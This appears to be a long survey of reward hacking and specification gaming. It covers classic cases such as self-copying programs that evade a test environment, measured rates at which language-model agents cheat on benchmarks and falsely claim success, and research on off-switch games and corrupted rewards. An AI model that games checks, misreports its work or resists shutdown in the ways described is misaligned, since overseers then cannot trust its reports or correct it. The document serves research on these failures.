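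GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, ranks candidate repairs by the number of tests they pass. For one faulty sorting program, the tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then got a perfect score because the tests had no answers to compare with.

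Other loopholes are in the data or the simulated physics. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored nearly everything they could sense. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could get a perfect score by eating every second item. The flaw was in this ordering, since the fitness function correctly rewarded eating food and avoiding poison, though Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions. In Feldt's 1997 simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, the fitness function favored braking systems that put little stress on the plane and pilot. Numbers too large for the computer's memory rolled over to zero, so the winning systems braked with enormous force, which the simulator recorded as zero.

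The case closest to Bostrom's treacherous turn involves self-copying programs far too simple to plan anything. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population eventually rose anyway, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones, and programs evolved that performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster outside it. These behaviors evolved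 without any intent to deceive, because the test eliminated only the mutants whose faster copying it detected. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main population itself.

### Krakovna's master list

By early 2018 several people were keeping lists of such cases. AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018) included any unexpected solution, "whether due to goal misspecification or successful optimization". In April, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published a stricter collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. It combined lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others with the cases from Lehman and colleagues, and anyone could submit more through a form. Each solution had to satisfy the stated objective literally but fail to solve the problem the designer had in mind. Krakovna wanted behaviors that were clearly hacks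 and not just poor solutions. This test excludes surprising but welcome moves, such as AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol.

The list began with 30 examples and gained about 20 more over the next year or two. DeepMind counted around 60 in April 2020, and contributors were still adding cases in 2021. The oldest examples are from the early 1980s, when a program called Eurisko gained credit by listing itself as the author of valuable items.

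Krakovna later judged that the list had a surprising amount of impact for about ten hours of work, mostly spent collating what others had found. She thought this was partly because the list was fun and had a standard format that was easy to cite. The list also helped her in arguments, because people who hear of a single case tend to reply that the designer should close that loophole, and that reply is less convincing after 50 cases. Other writers on AI safety were still linking to the list in July 2026.

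Krakovna also used the collection to separate two kinds of failure. The boat exploited a badly designed score, while an agent playing the arcade game Q\*bert exploited a bug in the game itself. The bug made the platforms blink and gave the agent nearly a million points, when the previous record was around 24,000. Krakovna counted the Q\*bert case as tampering with the implementation of the reward. She knew of no real case in which an agent had taken control of the channel that delivers its reward, and suspected that agents at the time had too few actions available to do so. The program that deleted GenProg's answer files comes fairly close, though the deletion began as a random change that selection then favored.

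### What anecdotes can establish

The listed cases of gaming come from reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, program repair and hand-built rules, and from laboratories that had no connection to AI safety and no reason to support its claims. They are good evidence for the claim in *Concrete Problems* that the causes are general.

The collected examples don't show how often objectives are gamed. Lehman and colleagues thought that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected was "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises people, but nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. The sample is also biased in more than one direction, because a funny failure is more likely to reach a mailing list than a dull one, and a subtle exploit that nobody noticed would appear in the literature as a success.

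Krakovna's argument from the number of examples also needs a qualification. Fifty loopholes show that competent people regularly fail to foresee them, but not that patching fails, because in most of the stories the researchers found the fault, fixed it and got what they wanted. Lehman and colleagues report that this happened in every GenProg case. In one exception, William Punch and some physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

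Even a good collection can get details wrong. In another Q\*bert exploit, the agent repeatedly lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. Lehman and colleagues report that the game, for some reason, doesn't count this as losing a life, but according to Krakovna's list, the agent earns enough points each time for an extra life.

MIRI's agenda had retold, as a parable, the story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned some other feature of the photographs. Gwern Branwen searched for the story's source for years and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never happened. The details vary between versions. MIRI's version puts the Soviet tanks in sunshine, while a 2017 New York Times article puts the American ones there. In some versions the network tells tanks from empty forest, in others real tanks from plywood ones, and what it learns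 may be the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. Branwen traced printed versions back to 1992 and found no original report behind any of them. The story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin recalled suggesting, after a talk on detecting tanks, that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Branwen found that the researchers had built their data set in a way that ruled this out.

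A newer story is also misleading. Researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by recognizing snow, to test whether people would spot the fault, but a 2017 article described it as a network that was supposed to tell the animals apart and learned to recognize snow instead. Branwen advises dropping the tank story and using real examples, which exist. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for MIRI, cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of networks trained to find pneumonia in X-rays. These networks had learned to recognize scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

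Most of the listed cases come from simulators and games, which invites the objection that the real world has no simulator bugs. Krakovna's list includes a few physical exceptions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and for not touching its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backward, because it had no bumpers at the back. Krakovna and colleagues answered the objection in 2020, using examples such as a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argued that the underlying problem was "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. The designer had assumed something false about the physics, probably without thinking about it. Someone who builds a system to manage road traffic may likewise assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent could find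 one.

In 2020 this was an argument by analogy, but it has since become much stronger. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and attacked several other targets. They apparently did this to cheat on tests whose designers had assumed that a model would look for the answers inside the tests.

### Measured rates in language-model agents

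Language models made it possible to measure how often gaming occurs, which the lists did not show, because a researcher can give the same model the same task hundreds of times and count the cases. The first attempts, in 2025, were narrow in scope. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported incidents in realistic software tasks, mainly with OpenAI's o3, and *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* used a single chess setting.

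Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. The model knows that the checker tests only whether every answer exists and has the right format, and it games the task if it invents an answer without mentioning the missing file. In another, a customer service bot should send every customer a link for rating its work. The paper measures how much more often the bot leaves out the link for a rude customer than for a friendly one, which separates gaming from accidental omissions. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

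The study also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was produced by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model's rate of gaming was higher in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 43 percent in settings without programming and 301 percent in settings with it, which is consistent with the heavy use of programming problems in this kind of training. Part of the increase may be due to greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to have a chance of gaming it. The study couldn't separate exploits that training had rewarded from a general style of reasoning that training encourages.

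Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build statistical models and to get the best score on a public test set. In two of the three tasks, the data contained a real pattern that an honest model could learn, and also a shortcut that worked only on the public test. In one of these, the target value for each record was

y = β·x + b + noise,

where x is the record's 50 measured features and b is an offset peculiar to the person or device that the record came from. An honest model can learn β. It can't predict b for somebody new, but the same people or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their earlier values. In the third task the labels were coin flips, and the honest answer was that there was nothing to learn. The researchers kept back a further test set, without the shortcuts, that the agents never saw.

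Language models acting as judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent where records shared a source, 72.5 percent where the public test contained near-copies of training records, and 16.3 percent for the coin flips. In half of the runs, the instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts.

| Agent | Without warning (%) | With warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
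| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

One could defend the agents in the first column, since they were told to maximize the public score and did. The agents in the second column are harder to excuse. The warning lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points, mostly because of GPT-5.4. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the problem, for instance by naming the shortcut, in at least 88 percent of the runs that both judges classed as hacking. Kimi's low figure is partly an artifact, because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did record experiments, the rate was 46.8 percent.

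Warnings worked better for Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who named the exact exploit the model should avoid. In their sales setting, where a model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, naming the exploit brought its rate close to zero. They point out that a developer would rarely know every possible exploit in advance, so warnings in practice would have to be vaguer.

Figures from the companies and from outside evaluators vary widely with the task. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditing model judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The research group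 Transluce examined transcripts of real programming sessions for false claims of success and weakened monitoring, and found severe cases in nearly 2 percent of them. The high figures come from tests where cheating was possible and often tempting, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary work.

These measurements only partly support the 2016 forecast that more sophisticated agents would hack their rewards more. The exploits have become more elaborate, but Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether they have become more frequent. Results from Cursor and the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed that more capable models generally cheat more, each with one company's models as an exception. Results from another benchmark, SpecBench, showed the opposite. Anthropic's tests also show a decline between two of its models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's report on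 Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5 percent of a set of impossible programming problems, against 45 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. With an instruction not to hack, the rates were 20 and 37.5 percent. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of instruction cut the newer model's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction than without it, 31.6 percent against 24.

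## Treating the stated reward as evidence of what was meant, 2016 to 2017

In every case of gaming described so far, the system's score was also its definition of success. In 2016 and 2017, a group at Berkeley that included Stuart Russell proposed separating the two. Their machine's one fixed aim would be to serve a person's actual objective, which it would not know at the start. It would treat whatever the person did, including pressing an off switch or writing down a reward, as evidence about that objective.

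### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method for inferring goals, takes a record of someone's behavior and looks for a reward function that this behavior would maximize. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in relying on this method. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get it for the person. Giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward solves this. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would alone. Someone who makes coffee that way teaches an onlooker very little, whereas a good teacher would explain the steps, point out the backup supplies and let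 the robot try.

Their alternative, which later authors usually call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. At each step both receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises them as it observes the human's actions.

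In the paper's example, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Counting both players' items, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. One of each is therefore the best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, while a person who ignored the robot would choose it only at θ = 0.5.

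Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot learned the reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert ones, on all three measures. An algorithm played the human in both conditions, so the experiment didn't show that people teach this way.

The best pair of strategies is the solution to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. Solving it is hard, though much easier than the general problem of coordinating two players with private information. The calculation also assumes that the players can agree on their strategies in advance, which the authors called infeasible with real people. Their answer to Wiener's warning was still "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all", and instead to design machines that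 provably converge to the right purpose.

### Why an uncertain robot would leave the switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a robot that is unsure what the human wants would resist shutdown, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Their robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

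Suppose the robot gives U = 10 a probability of 0.8 and U = −20 a probability of 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A rational human who knows U will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The general formula for the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either above or below zero. The human's decision gives the robot information about U that it can't get by acting alone. If the human pressed the switch at random, the press would give no such information, and waiting would be worth only a fraction of 4.

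The result therefore depends on the human's competence as well as the robot's uncertainty. If the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 8 − 12ε, and the robot does better by acting at once when ε is above one third. A robot that is certain about U can learn nothing from the human, and it will bypass anyone it expects to make a mistake that matters. Sometimes people want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

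Later work reached the same conclusion under other models of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a human with limited rationality who sends messages about her preferences, and again found that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

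A designer can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no idea which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They acknowledged that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. (Work on safely interruptible agents, from the same year, dealt with the separate problem of keeping interruptions from distorting what an agent learns.) The game also assumes that the human knows the value of the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes this assumption by letting each player see only part of the situation. Even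 a perfectly rational human may then stop a good plan because they lack a fact that the robot has, so the robot is no longer guaranteed to defer to the human.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) raised the more damaging objection that the robot's model of the human's reward may contain a bug. In Carey's example, a risky action is truly worth 2 − 52θ, a safe one is worth 1, and θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This robot prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5 percent of cases where the robot has the error and θ is 1, the human loses 50. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. A hard-coded shutdown command raises the average to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid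 the state in which the command works.

People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and a robot's uncertainty about its reward helps only if it happens to cover that mistake. Carey therefore preferred a guarantee that depends on one small, verified component over one that depends on the robot's entire model of human preferences. In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues listed uncertainty as one of three approaches to shutdown. The other two were making agents indifferent to being shut down and making them behave as if shutdown would never happen.

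### From a written reward back to the intended one

Most engineers in 2017 still told their agents what to do by writing a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treated that function as another piece of human behavior to interpret. They began with the reward design problem, in which a designer has a true reward in mind, a training environment and an idea of how the robot will behave there under any given reward. She chooses a proxy reward that makes the robot behave well in that environment. The proxy is therefore evidence of what she wants in the situations she considered, but reveals little about what she wants in others.

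Their central assumption is that a designer is likelier to write a proxy if it produces behavior in the training environment that is good by her true reward. As a formula,

P(proxy | true weights) ∝ exp(β × expected true value).

The rewards here are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps or grass cells on a route. A proxy's expected true value is the robot's expected score under the designer's true weights when it optimizes that proxy in training. β measures the designer's skill at choosing a proxy. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at high β she nearly always picks one of the best.

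The robot has to reason in the other direction, from the proxy it received to the true weights. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w),

where w is a candidate for the true weights, P(w) is its probability before the robot sees the proxy, and φ lists the average features of the behavior that the proxy produces in training. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ′) over all the proxies the designer could have written, each with its own features φ′. Dividing by Z(w) is necessary because some candidates make every proxy look good. A candidate that gave all routes 100 extra points, for instance, would otherwise seem very likely for no good reason.

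Z(w) also makes the calculation computationally demanding. There are usually infinitely many possible proxies, and for each one the robot must solve a planning problem to find out how it would have behaved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One estimates Z(w) from a random sample of proxies. The other runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched β expert demonstrations of the behavior that the proxy produces.

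Suppose a robot must reach a target and receives a reward of −1 for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes 8 steps and avoids lava. The designer never thought of lava, and the training map had none. The lava weight was always multiplied by zero in training, so it affects neither exp(β w·φ) nor Z(w). If lava values of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely before the robot saw the proxy, they remain equally likely afterward.

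| Value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the average still crosses the lava, because −4 is better than −8. Averaging replaces the three possible values with their mean, which discards the robot's uncertainty about them. Uncertainty mattered in the off-switch game because the robot could learn more before acting, but here it can't ask anyone. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −14 with −8 and takes the detour. It would also take the detour if the unfamiliar cell held a pot of gold worth 10, scoring −8 instead of 6.

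Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, as the paper's appendix explains. If the robot scores each route relative to the detour, the direct route scores −6, 4 or 14. Its worst case is below the detour's 0, so the robot takes the detour. If the robot scores each route relative to the direct one, the detour scores 6, −4 or −14. Its worst case is below the direct route's 0, so the robot crosses the lava. Only the reference point differs between the two calculations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results with the average behavior from training, probably because their test maps resembled the training map.

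### Lavaland

Their experiments used a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot was meant to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The researchers compared robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning with robots that took the proxy literally, measuring the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

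In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the danger was a side effect like the one in the example. A second version simulated reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. Since the proxy could equally well have relied on either sensor, the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as one. In both versions, inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that touched lava, though the paper shows the shares only in a bar chart.

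The harder versions had no lava feature. The robot saw each cell as 50 numbers, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The designer aimed for rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the proxy was a linear function of the 50 numbers, fitted to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains, and the results were about as good as in the simple versions. In the other condition, a classifier first labeled each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the proxy rewarded the labels. All the methods did much worse in this condition. The classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and on most maps there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as a target. Inverse reward design was also limited to rewards that were linear in the 50 numbers, while the behavior it was used to explain depended on labels that were not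 linear in them.

This condition is the closest to how an engineer might build such a robot, so its poor results matter more than the good ones elsewhere. The method also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, or close to one of them. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wanted. In the lava example, the robot is cautious only because −10 is on its list of possible values. With a list of 0, 5 and 10, it would cross the lava even if it assumed the worst value on the list. The model of the designer allows for random mistakes, but real designers may make the same mistake every time.

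The published NIPS reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) raised some of these points. One reviewer recommended acceptance but described the tests as toy problems and wanted to see a real task with a reward supplied by a person. Another found the central derivation confused until the authors clarified it, and asked what probabilities the robot should assign to possible true rewards before it observes the proxy.

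A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), partly tested the approach with people. Its method let people write a separate reward for each training environment, then combined these as evidence about one true reward. In two user studies, one with grid worlds and one with a robot arm, this took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing a single reward for all the environments, and the resulting reward lost 69.8 percent less value in new environments. But the 30 participants in the grid-world study were shown the desired behavior and only had to reproduce it by moving sliders, so they did not have to work out what they wanted.

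### Preferences and irrationality

All these methods assume something about how people's behavior relates to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this assumption can't be learned from observation. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R).

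Someone who eats cake every evening may like cake and act sensibly, hate cake and always do the opposite of what serves her, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. Every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behavior if the planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, is strange enough. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because all three descriptions can fit everything she would ever do.

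Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that choosing the simplest description doesn't solve the problem. Any program that contains a planner and a reward can compute the person's behavior, and a few more lines turn that behavior into a fixed routine with no preferences. This empty description is therefore about as short as any description can be. The reversed description, planner −p with reward −R, is about as short as the sensible one, p with R, because it differs only by two minus signs. The planner −p treats every reward as its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same behavior as p applied to R.

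They also argued that the sensible description is considerably longer than the empty one, since it must specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture, but the result about minus signs doesn't depend on it and applies directly to inverse reward design. Changing the sign of both β and w leaves exp(β w·φ) the same, so a competent designer who hates lava and a perfectly perverse one who loves it would write the same proxies. The robot infers the first only because its programmers made β positive.

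Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that machines can't learn preferences. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. A programmer can build in some of these assumptions, and a positive β is a very reasonable one. But the programmer then has to get the assumptions right, which is a milder form of the problem of writing down the right reward.

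### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an exact method that was exponentially faster and no longer required the human to be rational, but experiments still had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which the assistant has to help a human player build a house without seeing the plan that the human sees.

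A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, mostly learned to do nothing, because an assistant without enough information about the plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place. Four versions built between 0 and 7 percent of the house. AssistanceZero learns to predict the plan and the human's next actions, and uses these predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaZero does in chess. It built 27 percent, and the simulated human needed 158 building actions, compared with about 200 when building alone. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The players were impressed that it learned from corrections; for instance, when a player broke one misplaced block, it removed the others like it.

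In one attempt to help PPO, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They noted that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. During normal training, they could compute the true reward exactly by comparing the building with the plan. They suggested that assistance games could replace the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, with one language model playing a user with a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The judge's verdict would then be a proxy reward, so an assistant could game it.

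*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning methods for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. In the long run, the players earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. This guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

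Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, showed how a robot that is uncertain about the goal can still be impossible to correct. Their robot helps build one of two shapes from blocks. For an L, the next block could go on top or at the side, and for the other shape only the side makes sense. If the robot initially gives the other shape a probability of 0.3 and the human puts a block at the side, the probability rises to

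0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) ≈ 0.46.

This is still below one half, so the robot completes the L, and no other move by the human would have prevented it. The robot wrongly assumes that the human builds as if alone. A robot that expects the human to choose informative moves reasons that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top, so it builds the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a robot reasoning this way can identify the goal in one step in a special class of games, but assistance games in general remain too hard to solve while a robot is operating.

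Language models make it possible to apply the idea without solving the whole game. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model list possible meanings of an ambiguous request, simulate the user's answer to a question, and ask it only if the expected improvement outweighed the burden of asking. This is the calculation from the off-switch game, with a question in place of the switch. In tests on household tasks, with language models also playing the users, the agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences while asking roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44 percent. When users could easily correct the agent afterward, it often concluded that a question wasn't worth asking. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt their questions in this way, and they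 asked fewer questions when given longer to reason.

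## Formal models and test environments for faulty rewards, 2017

Inverse reward design assumed that the agent receives the reward exactly as its designer wrote it. In practice a reward passes through sensors, software and sometimes a person's judgment before it reaches the agent, and any of these can fail. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and the Australian National University worked out when an agent can still learn the true reward from false readings. Later that year DeepMind built a set of small test environments with faulty rewards and ran standard agents in them.

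### The delusion box

An earlier thought experiment, from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), places a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an action and a program for the box, and the program can replace whatever the agent would have observed. A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever.

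Ring and Orseau also calculated when the agent would start doing this. Suppose it gives the existence of such a box the probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The first is larger when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects r̄ = 0.5 will therefore use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, if not sooner.

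Changing what the agent wants doesn't necessarily help. An agent with a goal defined by its observations can program the box to show it the goal, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can program the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from a sequence it programmed itself.

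Bill Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The model must be accurate, but Hibbard thought an agent with a bad model, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, would have simpler problems than wireheading. His recommendation is close to Omohundro's advice to state objectives in terms of what happens in the world. The designer must still find the desired outcome inside a model that the agent has learned.

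### When observed and true rewards differ

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treated wireheading, broken sensors and badly written rewards as one problem. They added a corruption function C to the Markov decision process. If Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged everywhere else. The CoastRunners lagoon fits the same formula, with a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. They measured an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

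If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. These readings are correct in one possible world and reversed in another, where baking is truly worth 1 and showering 0. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − x per step in the first world and x in the second, so the larger loss is at least one half. The general proof also pairs each world with one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the observations stay the same. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half of the worst possible regret.

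Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that some states, such as the laboratory, are certainly free of corruption and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner can still miss nearly all the available true reward, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt.

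The same can happen to an agent that, as the Berkeley group had proposed, treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. With 100 risky states, of which two may be corrupt, either agent can lose 99 percent of the available reward in the worst case. After visiting every state, the second agent still chooses one whose observed reward is, by its estimate, the best evidence of a high true reward. It cannot check whether that state is corrupt.

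### Checking a state from outside it

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a robot that observes a falsely high reward while standing in a shower never gets evidence that the reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues proposed "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can also learn about the rewards of states it is not currently in.

In a simple example, two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) or (1, 1), because either reading may be false. If the agent instead receives information about both rewards in each state and gets (0, 1) both times, that pair must be right, because it could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

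The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, for example, seven observations are enough, because at least four are correct and a majority vote finds the true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe each state's reward from only one state. But it can hear a story about almost any situation from almost any state, and a supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is safely in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered learning from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning the safest methods.

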